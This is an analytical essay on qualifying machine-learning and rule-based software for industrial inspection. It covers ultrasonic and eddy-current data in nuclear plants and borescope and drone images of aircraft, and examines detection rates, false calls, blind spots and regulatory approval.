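In 2025 the Ringhals plant in Sweden became the first to use machine learning to evaluate data in a qualified ultrasonic inspection, according to *AI Takes on Key Role in Qualified Ultrasonic Testing* (Materials Evaluation, 2025). The inspection covered reactor vessel head penetrations, the openings where control-rod tubes pass through the reactor's lid. EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, helped develop it. *From Hours to Minutes* (EPRI Journal, 2025) gives the fullest account.

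A reactor head has 60 to 80 of these penetrations, and an analyst needs about 90 minutes to review each one, or 90 to 120 hours in total while the reactor is shut down. The ultrasonic record for one head is equivalent to about four miles of data, in which a flaw might take up a quarter of an inch. In American field trials, the model flagged about 3% of the data. At that rate, the analyst would have roughly 630 feet to read, almost all of it showing sound metal.

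Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, wanted the model to screen all the data before an analyst saw any. This is close to ENIQ's third use. The Swedish process kept separate open and blind stages. In the blind stage, the model had to find every flaw by itself before the analysts could start. It found them all, and every analyst who then took the test with the model's help passed.

Requiring the model to pass alone was the right test for triage, since no human would be certain to catch flaws the model missed. But the article does not give the number of flaws in the test, and a perfect score means little without it. Finding ten flaws out of ten, for example, shows only that the detection rate is at least 74%, at 95% confidence. The qualification body could also have relied on the technical justification.

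During the first of two outages, analysts distrusted the model and checked all the data themselves. Within several days they were confident that it was missing nothing, and in the second outage the plant relied on it from the start. In ENIQ's terms, the analysts moved from using the model for support towards using it for triage, although the software hadn't changed. A few days of agreement is weak evidence that the model misses nothing, because flaws are rare in this data. The qualification is much better evidence that it can find them.

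### Does a larger flaw have a better chance?

A POD curve normally rises with defect size, which makes sense for ultrasound because larger reflectors tend to return stronger echoes. But a neural network's score depends on patterns it learned from examples, and ordinary training doesn't force the score to rise with defect size. Very large cracks are rare, so the training data may contain few or none, and their echoes may look different from those of small cracks.

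The standard curve would hide such a weakness. With the illustrative values used earlier, b0 = 0 and b1 = 4, the logistic model predicts about a 1 in 50,000 chance of missing a 15 mm crack, even if the trial had no crack longer than 3 mm.

An experiment for the NRC shows that a model can miss flaws much deeper than those it was trained on. *Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) describes the work, done at two US national laboratories, Pacific Northwest (PNNL) and Oak Ridge. The researchers trained one research model on a steel plate with four saw cuts, each about 30% of the way through the plate. They then tested it on a section of steel pipe with three fatigue cracks, the deepest going 66% of the way through the wall. The model missed all 128 data samples that showed a flaw. Those samples come from only three cracks, and the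 part's shape and the type of flaw also changed, so the result does not isolate the effect of depth.

ENIQ notes a related difficulty with POD, which usually ties detection to a single number. Machine-learning systems rarely work from one, so an ordinary detection threshold is hard to apply to them. ENIQ's guidance also allows receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which plot the detection rate against the false-call rate as the threshold changes. But an ROC curve that pools flaws of every size can look excellent even when the model misses the few largest.

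A qualification body could address this by including large flaws in the trial and reporting results separately for each size range. A fixed rule that flags every echo above a certain strength could also serve as a backstop, since it would catch many large flaws whatever the network's score. Lindgren's *Validated and Deployable AI/ML for NDT Data Diagnostics* describes US Air Force projects that combine machine learning with rule-based and physics-based algorithms.

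### Making more flaws out of a few

Plants repair or replace cracked components, so real flaws are scarce, and developers often create extra examples. One common technique copies the signal of a known flaw into a scan of sound metal, sometimes after changing its position or strength. Another simulates the echoes from scratch. *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning*, published by Iikka Virkkunen and colleagues in 2021, was an early demonstration of a deep network detecting cracks in ultrasonic data. The model that Ringhals used was trained on field data from cancelled or decommissioned components, with virtual flaws added.

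ENIQ permits this kind of training data if the developer discloses and justifies it, for instance by physical reasoning or by studies that compare simulated signals with real ones. Augmentation can teach a model to ignore irrelevant differences. Elen and colleagues tried alterations including horizontal shifts, changes in gain and several kinds of noise, and concluded that the richness of the training data affects accuracy.

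Augmented flaws are much less useful for proving performance. Fifty copies of one crack at different positions can test whether position matters, but they count as only one crack. If the same software makes the flaws for both training and qualification, the model may also learn to recognise traces left by the copying process, and would then do well in the trial but badly on a natural crack. The best protection is to include real flaws in the qualification set, even if there are only a few.

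EPRI (2026) describes a project on ultrasonic data synthesisers, programs meant to produce realistic signals at a lower cost than traditional methods. Cheaper synthetic data will make it easier to build large training sets, but it won't provide more real cracks to test against.

### From the trial to the plant

Recommended Practice 13 states that a model's performance is "expected to carry on unaltered in the actual inspection setting", whereas human inspectors' results vary. It cites no field evidence for the claim about models. The first contributor listed, Virkkunen, was from Trueflaw, a Finnish company that sells machine-learning software for inspection. The others were from a nuclear vendor, qualification and inspection bodies, and research institutes.

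Part of the claim follows from freezing the model. A frozen model gives the same output for the same data, and fatigue does not affect it. But its accuracy will stay the same only if the data stay similar, and a worn probe, a rougher surface or a slightly different weld can change the signals. Elsewhere in the same guidance, ENIQ expects performance to deteriorate on data that the training set did not represent well.

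The American results show how uneven transfer can be. Trained on the same plate in both cases, the research model missed every flaw sample in one pipe section but found 262 of 270 (about 97%) in another, with no false calls. The second section included saw cuts as well as cracks, which may have helped. *Assessment of classification results of welding defects on UT testing signals* (2025) also treats transfer from one dataset to another as a research problem.

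These experiments also show that ENIQ's early warning, a rise in false calls, can reveal some failures but not all. On the pipe section where the model missed every flaw, it made no false calls in 352 sound samples, so a plant watching only the false-call rate would have seen no problem. A different model, designed to detect anomalies, behaved more as ENIQ expects. On the other pipe section, it found 268 of 269 flaw samples but also flagged 183 of 327 sound ones. A plant could also measure misses directly by periodically running scans of known flaws through the system.

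Commercial software has done better than the worst research model. Elen and colleagues tested Trueflaw's product, Box, on dissimilar metal welds, which join parts made of different metals. They collected the test data by the same procedure as the software's training data, so the test was fairly favourable. The version they received in April 2025 found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 out of 40. The 95% bounds on the detection rate were 81% and 99%, so the trial did not demonstrate a 90% rate.

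Only 44% of the indications that counted as calls were real flaws, so there were about 47 false calls alongside the 37 detections. These figures exclude duplicates. In one example, the software produced six indications for two flaws, and the graders discarded four. The researchers could not score how closely the software's boxes overlapped the true flaws because the location data were too limited. That would leave an important part of the performance unmeasured for triage, where positioning matters almost as much as detection.

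Elen confirms in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections* that a newer version found all the flaws but made more false calls. The newer version may be better, but lowering the threshold on the old model could have had a similar effect. To find out, the researchers would need to compare the versions at the same false-call rate, preferably on flaws the developer had learned nothing about from the first test. A plant that had qualified the April version would also have to submit the new one to its qualification body before using it.

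### American rules and continuing tests

American plants follow the code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose Section XI covers inspections during a plant's working life. *The Technical Basis Supporting ASME Code, Section XI, Appendix VIII* (Doctor, Cumblidge and colleagues, 2013) explains the appendix's requirements for demonstrating the performance of ultrasonic inspection systems. The code already had an article on computer algorithms, and automated analysis helps inspectors read eddy-current data from steam generators.

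*NDE-related Action Items* (Orihuela and Swain, 2025) described a proposal to extend that article, VIII-4200, to machine learning, with guidance on using and qualifying such systems. A companion proposal would define "machine learning", "assisted data analysis" and "autonomous data analysis". The distinction between assisted and autonomous analysis resembles the one between ENIQ's second and third uses and its fourth. As of January 2025, neither proposal had gone to a ballot.

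American developers have mostly aimed to assist analysts. EPRI ran its first field trials on head penetrations in 2022 and 2023. According to EPRI Journal, analysts tried the software separately from the formal inspections, which let them find problems without putting an inspection at risk. EPRI is also working on core shrouds, the steel cylinders around the fuel in some reactors. *AI/ML for Core Shroud and Core Barrel UT Analysis* (Seuaciuc-Osorio, 2025) lists measuring flaw length as a goal alongside detecting flaws. Under ENIQ's approach, that measurement would need qualification too, because an analyst may accept the software's figure.

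The design of the alerts affects how much evidence developers need. EPRI says a model can flag a whole region or draw a box around the indication. Boxes give the analyst more information, but they require more training data with more detailed labels, and a more complex model. Flagging regions may be enough for some inspections, while others need boxes to distinguish a flaw from other nearby echoes.

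The agenda for the NRC's January meeting with industry included developing an AI qualification protocol, human factors, virtual flaws and the NRC's view of machine learning (*Public Meeting Schedule*, 2026). In June 2026, PNNL was still evaluating a tool that screens ultrasonic data and flags the most important signals for inspectors (PNNL, 2026). According to *EPRI Journal*, regulators support uses that keep analysts involved, but analysis without human review would require substantially more evidence and rule changes.

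## Software that reads eddy-current data from steam generators

Nuclear plants have used software to analyse inspection data since the early 1980s, decades before Ringhals qualified a machine-learning model. Most of that experience comes from inspecting steam-generator tubes, where software has been taking over work from people for longer than in any other safety inspection. Most of the programs follow written rules instead of learning from examples.

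In a pressurised-water reactor, hot radioactive water from the core flows through thousands of metal tubes inside a steam generator. Heat passes through the tube walls and boils clean water on the other side, and the steam drives the turbine. The tubes are the thinnest part of the barrier around the reactor coolant, with walls often little more than a millimetre thick. If one breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam system.

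### Reading a tube from the inside

Technicians push a bobbin probe, whose coil is wound around its axis, to the far end of a tube and record data as they pull it back, typically at about half a metre a second. As in the fastener-hole inspection, the coil induces currents in the metal. A flaw disturbs these currents, which changes the coil's impedance (its opposition to alternating current) by roughly one part in a million.

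Analysts look mainly at the signal's voltage, which measures its strength, and its phase angle, which varies with the flaw's depth and helps show whether the flaw began on the inner or outer surface. Steel support plates, dents and deposits also produce signals, which can be much larger than a crack's. The instrument therefore works at several frequencies at once, and analysts combine the readings to cancel most of the signal from a support plate.

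A bobbin coil responds to the tube's whole circumference at once, so its signal gives little information about a flaw's shape. Plants re-inspect doubtful places with a rotating probe, which produces a detailed map. At the speeds used in the trial described next, the rotating probe takes about 40 times as long as the bobbin coil to cover the same length of tube.

### Two readers and a resolution team

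The usual safeguard against a missed flaw is to have two people read the same data. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government research centre, copied the industry's procedure for a trial reported in the NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009). A primary and a secondary analyst each read all the data independently. Two resolution analysts then reviewed whatever either had reported, and if they could not agree, an independent analyst made the final decision. The resolution analysts did not look at a piece of tube if neither reader had reported anything on it. The independent analyst checked a sample of 40 of the 3,600 pieces for missed flaws.

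Independent readings can differ a lot. Two inspections of a generator retired from the Surry plant in Virginia reported 773 and 1,041 indications on the outer surfaces of the tubes. According to the NRC, the inspections agreed on 84% of the indications in the shorter list and 61% of those in the longer one.

The resolution step can discard flaws that analysts reported correctly. Argonne's researchers examined three cracks that had divided the analysts, each read by 11 teams, for 33 cases in total. Every analyst correctly reported the crack in 13 cases, and in four more the resolution analysts made the right decision although at least one reader had missed it. In another 13, the resolution analysts dismissed a correct call. Everyone missed the crack in the remaining three. At least one team member had reported the crack in 30 of the 33 cases, but the final answer was right in 17. These cracks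 were unusually hard, but the NRC document suggests limiting the resolution analysts' influence over such calls.

### From second reader to single pass

Developers first had to show that a program could match human analysts. *Automated analysis of eddy current data* describes an early system, Intelligent Eddy Current Data Analysis, which its developers compared with independent human analysts and judged equivalent in speed, accuracy and precision. Plants could then assign one of the two readings to a program and the other to a person.

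That arrangement became very common. Zetec's *Take Control of Your Future* (2016), a sales brochure from a leading maker of this software, states that over 95% of plants surveyed used automated analysis for the secondary reading. It attributes the figure to an EPRI survey presented at a 2015 workshop, but does not give the number of plants or the wording of the question. The figure is good evidence that the practice was widespread, but it is second-hand, from a vendor, and more than ten years old, so it is not a reliable estimate of the exact share today.

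In dual-pass automated analysis, programs do both readings. In single-pass analysis, one automated system running several algorithms replaces the two separate readings. The survey forecast that the use of software for primary or single-pass analysis would grow by more than 30% within two inspection cycles. Zetec's *Customer Success Story Major Utility* (2020) describes its RevospECT program as suitable for primary, secondary or single-pass analysis. Framatome, a French nuclear supplier, wrote in 2023 that plants had used its AIDA system more than 150 times, at over 57 reactor units, in 19 years. The company advertises an analysis time of one or two seconds per tube and a crew about a third the usual size. It does not say how many of the inspections were single-pass.

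Vendors give several reasons for the change. Zetec cites a shortage of experienced analysts, pressure for shorter shutdowns, and array probes, which carry many coils and produce about ten times as much data as a bobbin probe. Quality Magazine's *Advancing NDT Analysis* argues for full automation because analysts have more complicated data to review and less time to do it. These are good reasons to want automation, but they aren't evidence of how many flaws a program misses.

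### Written rules and learned ones

The NRC's 2016 *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (NUREG/CR-7217) names four American products: the predecessor of Framatome's AIDA (then sold by AREVA), Corestar's AutoVISION, Westinghouse's ADS and Zetec's CDS. It describes conventional tools of this kind as expert systems, in which a specialist sets voltage thresholds and rules and the program reports signals that satisfy them. Later brochures from Zetec and Framatome describe detection algorithms and comparisons with past inspections but do not mention machine learning.

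The NRC sponsored work on neural networks to detect and evaluate common tube flaws, including when dents, deposits and support plates complicated the signal. But the decades of service that vendors cite come largely from rule-based programs, so they are weak evidence that a neural network is reliable. An engineer can trace a rule-based program's miss to the threshold or rule that rejected the signal, but tracing a miss through a neural network's millions of learned weights is much harder.

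### How EPRI qualifies the software

American plants follow EPRI's guidelines for examining steam generators. According to the NRC, these require analysis software to pass two stages of testing. The vendor normally handles the first, in which the software analyses recorded signals from EPRI's automated analysis performance demonstration database. It must demonstrate a probability of detection of at least 80%, with 90% confidence, for every category of flaw. The second stage uses signals chosen for the particular plant, including signals from damage already found there and at similar plants. The plant then records the approved settings, and an independent qualified analyst must review and approve any change to them.

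The first stage is easier than the 29-flaw test described earlier. A program that found 11 flaws out of 11 would meet the 80% standard, because a program with a true rate of only 80% would find all 11 less than 9% of the time. If the testers allowed one miss, they would need 18 flaws. A program could also meet EPRI's minimum rate in every category and still miss a substantial share of flaws.

False calls are recorded in the first stage but do not affect the result, so a program could meet the detection requirement by reporting every signal in the database. A plant may take false calls into account in the second stage.

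Pooling flaws of different depths can also make a technique seem better at finding the shallower ones than it is. For one bobbin technique used at support plates without dents, EPRI reported a POD of 89% for flaws at least 60% of the way through the wall. In the NRC round-robin, human teams found about 70% of outer-surface cracks at support plates that were 60% of the way through the wall. These figures are compatible because EPRI's group includes much deeper flaws, which are easier to find. A plant that wants to know how well it can find a 60% crack needs a figure for cracks of that depth.

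When software does both readings, EPRI's guidelines call for two independent systems, and they define independence by the type of algorithm. Two products from different vendors may not count as independent if they detect flaws in similar ways. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the software characterised the signals. The NRC's account is based on the 2006 edition. Framatome cites a later edition, Revision 8, and advertises compliance with its provisions for a single integrated analysis using several algorithms.

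### The Argonne study

Argonne tested Zetec's CDS on the same recorded mock-up data it had used for the human teams, so their results could be compared directly. The mock-up has 400 tubes, each made of nine sections about 30 cm long. Each section imitates a support, the tubesheet (the thick plate that holds the tube ends), or the free span between supports. The NRC document lists 311 flaws, mostly stress-corrosion cracks that the researchers grew in the laboratory. Half of the flaws went more than 80% of the way through the wall. Argonne included many deep flaws because they matter most for safety, so an overall detection rate from the mock-up would be higher than one from a typical plant.

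CDS first locates the supports and tube ends, since it applies different rules in different places. Zetec calls each set of rules a "sort". A signal has to meet every condition in a sort, such as a minimum voltage and a phase angle in the expected range. If several sorts cover the same stretch of tube, a signal only has to satisfy one. Adding a sort can therefore find more flaws but also creates more false calls, while adding a condition to a sort reduces false calls but can miss more flaws.

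The researchers began with 13 training tubes. The program missed several flaws with its first settings, so they lowered thresholds and changed the detection method. They tried the new settings on 12 test tubes, attended a two-day workshop at Zetec, and then adjusted the settings using all 25 tubes. They then ran the program on the whole mock-up, including those 25. This was a careful engineering study but not a blind trial, because the people choosing the settings knew which flaws the program had missed.

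| Part of the tube | Sorts for flaws | Flaws missed | False calls | Detection compared with the average human team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support plates | Several | 12 | 93 | Higher |
| Support plates | One | 23 | 49 | Lower |
| Free span | Two | Not given | 175 | Higher |
| Free span | One | Slightly more | 81 | Higher |

The comparisons in the last column cover only lengthwise stress-corrosion cracks. Run on the same data, the program detected more or fewer of these cracks at the support plates than the human teams did, depending on which group of settings it used. Nearly all the extra cracks missed with a single sort were in dented sections. In the free span, the second sort more than doubled the false calls and only slightly improved detection.

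The human teams had a false-call rate of 0.1% in the free span, or about two false calls per team across the mock-up's 2,000 free-span sections, against 81 or 175 for the program. The real gap is smaller, because the program's total can include several calls on one signal and calls on magnetic markers that the analysts had been told to ignore. False calls at the support plates are harder to compare. The analysts' rate there was 1.7% away from dents but 44% at dents, where they deliberately report almost anything suspicious and rely on the rotating probe to clear it. Most of the program's false calls at supports were also at dents.

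The study concludes that automated screening can match or beat manual analysis if the plant accepts more false calls. But it did not compare people and software at the same false-call rate, and human teams might also have found more cracks if they had reported as many doubtful signals. The researchers also used the human false-call rate to fix the low end of the program's probability-of-detection curves, although the program's own rate was higher, so the curves deserve little weight for very shallow flaws.

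### What the program missed

Many of the missed flaws had signals too weak to reach the voltage threshold. Others were in dents, where the program sometimes reported the dent but not the crack. A third group had strong signals of the wrong shape. One free-span crack was clearly visible in the data, but the program rejected it because its phase angle was outside the permitted range.

The software failed most consistently on intergranular attack, corrosion that spreads along the boundaries between the metal's grains. Its signals vary in ways that fit neither the rules for cracks nor those for wear. In the free span, nearly all the missed flaws with fairly large signals were of this type, and the researchers found no settings that detected it reliably without risking an unacceptable number of false calls. Human teams found it easily once it was more than 40% of the way through the wall. The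 mock-up had only 13 such flaws, so this difference is only suggestive, but it makes sense, since analysts have no fixed minimum voltage and can report a signal because it looks odd.

Small changes in settings also affected detection. It fell when the researchers raised the free-span voltage thresholds from 0.5 volts to 0.6 in one sort and 0.7 in the other, as a plant might do to cope with noisy data. It fell further when they also set the program to ignore signals with an estimated depth under 10%. Some of the cracks missed this way were deeper than estimated.

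The comparison was not possible at the tubesheet. Argonne had expanded the tubes mechanically to fit, and the uneven metal produced so much noise that over 30% of defect-free sections near the top of the tubesheet gave false calls. Plants inspect that region with rotating probes anyway.

The NRC document lists other reasons a program can miss a flaw, unrelated to the flaw's signal. The program may mislabel a support and apply the wrong rules, or its settings may leave a gap between two regions of the tube. New kinds of damage are a particular concern because nobody has written rules for them. The document recommends keeping manual analysis in the process, especially when software replaces both readers. The work ended in January 2012, so the miss counts describe an older product than those now on sale. However, a newer rule-based program would still need suitable rules for unfamiliar damage.

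### Shared blind spots

Two readers who each miss 10% of flaws jointly miss only 1%, provided that their errors are independent. Now suppose that 5% of flaws are invisible to both readers. Each still misses 10% overall, so each misses 5 of the 95 visible flaws in every hundred, or about 5.3% of them. If their errors on the visible flaws are independent, the share of all flaws that both miss is

0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² ≈ 0.053

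or about 5.3%, more than five times the first figure. A third reader with the same blind spot would reduce it only to about 5.0%.

Testers can find this problem by giving both readers the same known flaws and counting how many both miss. Comparing the readers' reports during an inspection cannot reveal it, because neither report includes a flaw that both readers missed. When each reader misses 20 of 200 flaws, testers should expect about two joint misses if the errors are independent and ten or eleven in the example above, though each reader would score 90% in both cases.

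The 1% figure also depends on the resolution analysts keeping every flaw that either reader reports. Two readers who each independently miss 10% of flaws will disagree on 18% of them. If the analysts wrongly dismiss a third of those, the team misses 7% of all flaws.

Two programs are unlikely to be fully independent. Even if they use different algorithms, as EPRI requires, they may read the same recording from the same coil. They may also have passed tests on the same database, in which case both could miss a type of damage absent from it. Framatome calls AIDA's several algorithms independent and says that AIDA also duplicates the steps that calibrate the data and locate the supports. This duplication should protect against some errors, such as a mislabelled support, but it cannot recover a signal that the probe didn't pick up.

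A person and a program differ more than two people do, as intergranular attack shows, and a program doesn't get tired. But they still read the same recording, and a flaw may barely show in it. All 11 human teams missed one patch of wear at a support plate, almost 50% of the way through the wall, because the bobbin signal was almost impossible to see. A person and a program may also share assumptions, since the rules in conventional programs partly imitate the way analysts work. The NRC round-robin notes that analysts have preconceived ideas of what a flaw should look like and may not pursue one that looks different. A neural network could have different strengths, but one trained on labels from analysts' reports would learn some of their misses. People may also make less effort when they know there is another reader.

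Comparing a tube's data with its own earlier inspections is a more distinct kind of check, because a program can flag a change without a rule for what the flaw should look like. Zetec sells this as an additional method of detection. The comparison needs good records from the same tube, and it will show no change for a flaw that was present in the earlier inspections and has not grown.

A different probe adds data that rereading the old recording cannot, but it still matters how a plant combines the results. One crack in the mock-up went 99% of the way through the tube wall. It gave a strong bobbin-coil signal, between 4.5 and 8 volts, but only about 0.2 volts on the rotating probe, and teams reading the rotating-probe data missed it. Plants use the rotating probe to confirm or dismiss what the bobbin coil finds, so a plant could have dismissed a correct report of this crack.

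## AI inspection of aircraft engines and airframes

Argonne's researchers counted the flaws that steam-generator software missed. Such counts are scarce for the AI products that airlines now use, whose makers mostly advertise time savings. Some work with borescopes, the cameras that technicians pass inside an engine to look at its blades, and others work with drones that photograph the outside of an aircraft. People still decide what to do about damage, but the software may affect which images they study and for how long.

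### Borescopes

Because opening an engine for every inspection would take far too long, technicians push a borescope through a small port in the casing and turn the engine slowly so the blades pass the lens one by one. They compare any nick, crack or burnt patch with the limits in the maintenance manual. Damage beyond those limits can mean taking the engine off the wing.

Most of the new software is for high-pressure turbine blades, which sit just behind the combustion chamber. The gas there is hotter than 1,600°C, according to Rolls-Royce's *Intelligent borescope method*. None of the accounts of borescope products cited here includes a miss rate or a false-call rate.

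GE Aerospace's blade inspection tool guides trained technicians as they capture images of the blades, then uses AI to help them identify which images to review. The technicians still judge the damage. AviTrader's *GE Aerospace deploys AI-enabled tool to enhance aircraft engine inspections* reports that the tool had been used for three years on the GEnx, an engine for wide-body aircraft, before GE began supplying it to more than a dozen workshops and to customers who service the smaller LEAP engine. GE claims the tool halves inspection time.

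A buyer would need to know whether technicians still look at the images that the AI does not select. If they don't, GE's system is triaging the images by deciding which ones a person sees. The 50% figure for time saved doesn't show whether this is happening, because better-organised images would save time even if technicians looked at all of them.

In April, GE Aerospace (2026) and the borescope maker Waygate Technologies released inspection templates that mainly standardise data capture. The borescope's screen shows an overlay and a sample image of the recommended view, and the inspector moves the camera until the picture matches. The software labels the images and can measure length, area, depth and profile in three dimensions, but the inspector still assesses the blade.

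GE gives no measurement error for the templates, although an error could change the disposition, as with the PANI operators who underestimated large defects.

In a deal reported in July 2026, Pratt & Whitney bought Aiir Innovations, an Amsterdam company whose software analyses borescope video to help inspectors assess what they see (Epstein, *Pratt & Whitney Adds AI to Borescope Inspections after Latest Purchase*). Customers already use the software on the V2500, which powers many Airbus A320s, and Pratt & Whitney has finished pilot tests on two other engines. The company says reports that once took substantial time now take minutes, and that the software becomes more accurate by adapting to inspectors' feedback.

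That feedback makes the software harder to validate unless Pratt & Whitney freezes and retests each version, as ENIQ requires in nuclear plants. Epstein does not describe how the updates work.

The feedback can also be wrong, just as inspectors were wrong about the fan blade on flight 1175. Blades that a laboratory has cut open or examined by a second method would provide more reliable labels.

Rolls-Royce uses AI closer to the disposition decision, which the company calls sentencing. Technicians photograph the blades through standard overlays, and algorithms analyse the images for wear and help staff decide what to do with the blades. The company says the algorithms work "with exceptional precision" but gives no figure for it.

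Rolls-Royce also wants to avoid removing engines unnecessarily, which it says can happen when inconsistent images lead to very cautious decisions. Clearer images could reduce these removals without increasing the amount of missed damage. Raising the threshold for reporting damage would also reduce removals, but more damage would be missed. An airline that saw only the fall in removals could not tell which change had caused it.

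Japan Airlines developed its own system with the software company CRESCO. According to the airline's *Launch of Jointly Developed System to Accelerate DX for Aircraft Engine Inspections*, the program extracts pictures of individual blades from the video, marks damage automatically and lets mechanics compare a blade with its earlier images. That comparison could reveal surface damage that grows between inspections, but not an internal crack like the one in flight 1175's blade.

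### Drones

Airlines inspect the outside of an aircraft on a schedule and after events such as lightning strikes, which can leave small burn marks on the skin. Inspectors normally reach the upper surfaces from lifts and platforms. A drone can instead take overlapping photographs for people to examine from the ground. Suppliers of such drones include Donecle, from Toulouse, and Mainblades, a Dutch company.

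Aviation Week's *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution* reports Delta Air Lines' claim that its drones photograph a narrow-body aircraft in under 90 minutes and a wide-body in under two hours, while a manual inspection averages about 16 hours. The drone times cover only taking the photographs, which someone must still examine to complete the inspection.

Dejan Borota, the chief executive of Mainblades, says that users take 20 to 30 seconds to assess each photograph. He mentions sets of 200 and 800 photographs, so one person would need about 1.1 to 6.7 hours per set. Even at 6.7 hours, the time saving would be large if Delta's 16-hour figure is right. Delta also shortens the wait by reviewing the first photographs while the drone is still flying.

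Mainblades hopes AI will reduce the review time per photograph to less than 10 seconds. A reviewer could then check 800 photographs in just over two hours, but would have little time to notice damage the software had not marked.

Japan Airlines is trying Donecle's Iris GVI drone in its hangars for general visual inspection (GVI), a broad check for obvious damage. Cardoso (2026) reports in *Japão testa drones autônomos para inspeção de aviões* that the airline has been comparing conventional inspections with the drone's images since late June 2026. The technology can identify, map and measure possible damage, but in the planned procedure the drone collects the images and maintenance staff analyse them.

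Later phases will cover lightning strikes and regular paint checks, and will involve Japan's transport ministry, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Les drones d’inspection de Donecle s’essaient à la flotte de Japan Airlines* (2026). Neither account gives results from the comparison.

Such a comparison cannot reveal damage that both inspections missed, as with two readers of steam-generator data. If only the drone's reviewers report a mark, someone has to recheck the aircraft to see whether it is real. Testing drones on known defects, as the FAA did with inspectors, could give a miss rate for each type and size of damage.

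### How a tool gets into the maintenance manual

American maintainers must follow the manufacturer's instructions or use another method that the FAA accepts, so an airline needs authorisation before its inspectors can work from drone images. Matthieu Claybrough, Donecle's chief executive, told Aviation Week that there are two ways to get a drone authorised.

An airline can add drone inspection to its maintenance manual and submit the change to its national authority, with evidence that the new method is equivalent to the old one. A single document can cover every type of aircraft in the fleet, but other airlines cannot rely on it. Repair organisations can also seek acceptance. Jet Aviation in Switzerland, for example, is allowed to use drones for general visual and lightning-strike inspections on all the aircraft it handles.

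The aircraft's manufacturer can instead test the drone and list it in the aircraft's maintenance manual as another way to do a task. This usually takes longer, because manufacturers tend to work through one task or one aircraft type at a time, but once the manual includes the drone, every operator of that type can use it. Airbus has approved drones from Donecle and Mainblades, and Boeing has added both to its 737 manual.

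An airline with both options can rely on the manufacturer's approval or make its own case for using the drone. Claybrough says the manufacturer takes on more of the responsibility when it gives the approval. Borota nevertheless sees more operators making their own case, because they can then decide which tasks to use the drone for and under what conditions.

Delta made its own case to the FAA for drone inspections. In autumn 2023 it sent the agency data from an experiment that compared them with traditional inspections across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types. Delta had invited FAA staff to watch the experiment. According to Aviation Week's *Delta Obtains FAA Acceptance For Drone Inspections On Mainline Fleet*, the FAA accepted the drone inspections in February 2024, and they were added to the maintenance manual in June. Delta first used them on aircraft struck by lightning.

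The FAA accepted Delta's plan for using the drones, according to the airline's own announcement, *Industry first* (Richardson, 2024). This is narrower than certifying the drone itself, and another airline with the same model would have to make its own case or rely on the manufacturer's manual. Borescope software can also come into use through the manual. GE says its templates fully match the manual's tasks, so an inspector who follows the templates is also following the manufacturer's instructions.

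Aviation Week describes the design of Delta's experiment but gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot judge how strict its test of equivalence was. In a hypothetical test, inspectors find 40 of 50 known marks by eye and 40 of another 50 in drone photographs. With so few marks, the 95% margin on the difference is about 16 percentage points either way, so the true detection rate could be about 16 points lower for the drone inspection than for inspection by eye.

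Equivalence also only requires a new inspection method to perform as well as the existing one. A drone inspection could match the unaided inspectors in the FAA's trial and still miss about half of the lap-joint cracks.

### Whether approval covers the software

The drone approvals described above allow a person to look for damage in photographs instead of at the aircraft, but they do not allow software to replace that person. Borota told Aviation Week in 2025 that regulators still required people to look through the photographs. Delta's maintenance team reviews every photograph, and the airline said it needed many more discussions with regulators before it could disclose any plans for AI.

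Singapore's aviation authority had received no request to use AI in drone inspections. It said a company wanting to do so would have to show results similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's. When asked about certifying such software, the FAA and EASA pointed to their AI road maps.

The software can already affect the inspection, even though a person still reviews the photographs. Mainblades includes AI in its product, and some customers use it to shorten their viewing time. ENIQ would class this as support and would want the model qualified. The drone approvals rely on a person seeing every image, but the published accounts don't show how long that person must spend on each one.

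Claybrough says that technicians are good at finding large or unexpected damage, while AI is better at finding small cracks and lightning marks, but the article gives no figures to support this. Donecle's first step is to combine technicians and AI. It later wants the AI to assess the "easy images" by itself, which might remove 500 of the 1,000 photographs of a large aircraft from the technician's workload.

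This would be triage, with people no longer reviewing half of the photographs. If Claybrough is right that people are better than AI at finding unexpected damage, AI alone would be more likely to miss such damage in those photographs. Claybrough does not expect fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks until around 2028.

Adding other sensors to a drone raises a separate problem, because their existing approvals may not apply in the air. Donecle has combined its drone with a sensor from 8tree that measures dents. The companies claim that the combination is 50 times faster than manual methods, and Claybrough expects the manufacturers' existing approvals of the handheld sensor to speed up acceptance. Borota cautions that manufacturers approved these sensors for a certain accuracy, but a drone vibrates, which could affect the measurement.

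Donecle is also testing thermal cameras that can find water or separated layers inside composite skins. Borota objects that a general visual inspection does not cover the inside of the structure, and that an airline might have to ground an aircraft because of what the camera showed. Finding hidden damage could improve safety, but inspectors would need agreed acceptance criteria to decide whether the aircraft may fly.

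### The damage detector in EASA's research project

EASA managed a two-year project called MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) to identify practical ways for developers to meet its guidance on AI. Airbus Protect (a subsidiary of Airbus), LNE (the French national testing laboratory) and Numalis (a company that checks the reliability of AI) did the work. One of their three test cases was software that looks for dents and lightning damage in photographs of airframes. None of the three organisations had submitted this software to EASA for approval before the project.

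EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), the project's final report, describes a detector, a step that generates windows within the image, and a classifier. The classifier builds on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Developers add new layers and train them on labelled pictures of aircraft damage. This method needs fewer aircraft photographs than training a network from scratch, but the system still needs examples of the damage and conditions it will encounter in service.

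The system has to work indoors and outdoors, at night and in changing weather, as long as the lighting and blur are "acceptable". Somebody has to define "acceptable" and reject photographs that fall short. If the software processes a blurred photograph anyway and marks nothing, the reviewer may assume the aircraft's skin is undamaged.

The project used several performance targets. One part of the final report sets a target of the same accuracy as a human inspection, and another sets a first target of about 80%, with a focus on finding true damage. The executive summary, EASA's *MLEAP*, gives 95%, with the aim of detecting all or most of the damage. If these percentages refer to the share of damage found, the software could miss 20 marks in a hundred under the 80% target and five under the 95% target. The human-accuracy target is harder to define because inspectors in the FAA's trials differed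 so much. None of the targets specifies a size of dent or burn mark.

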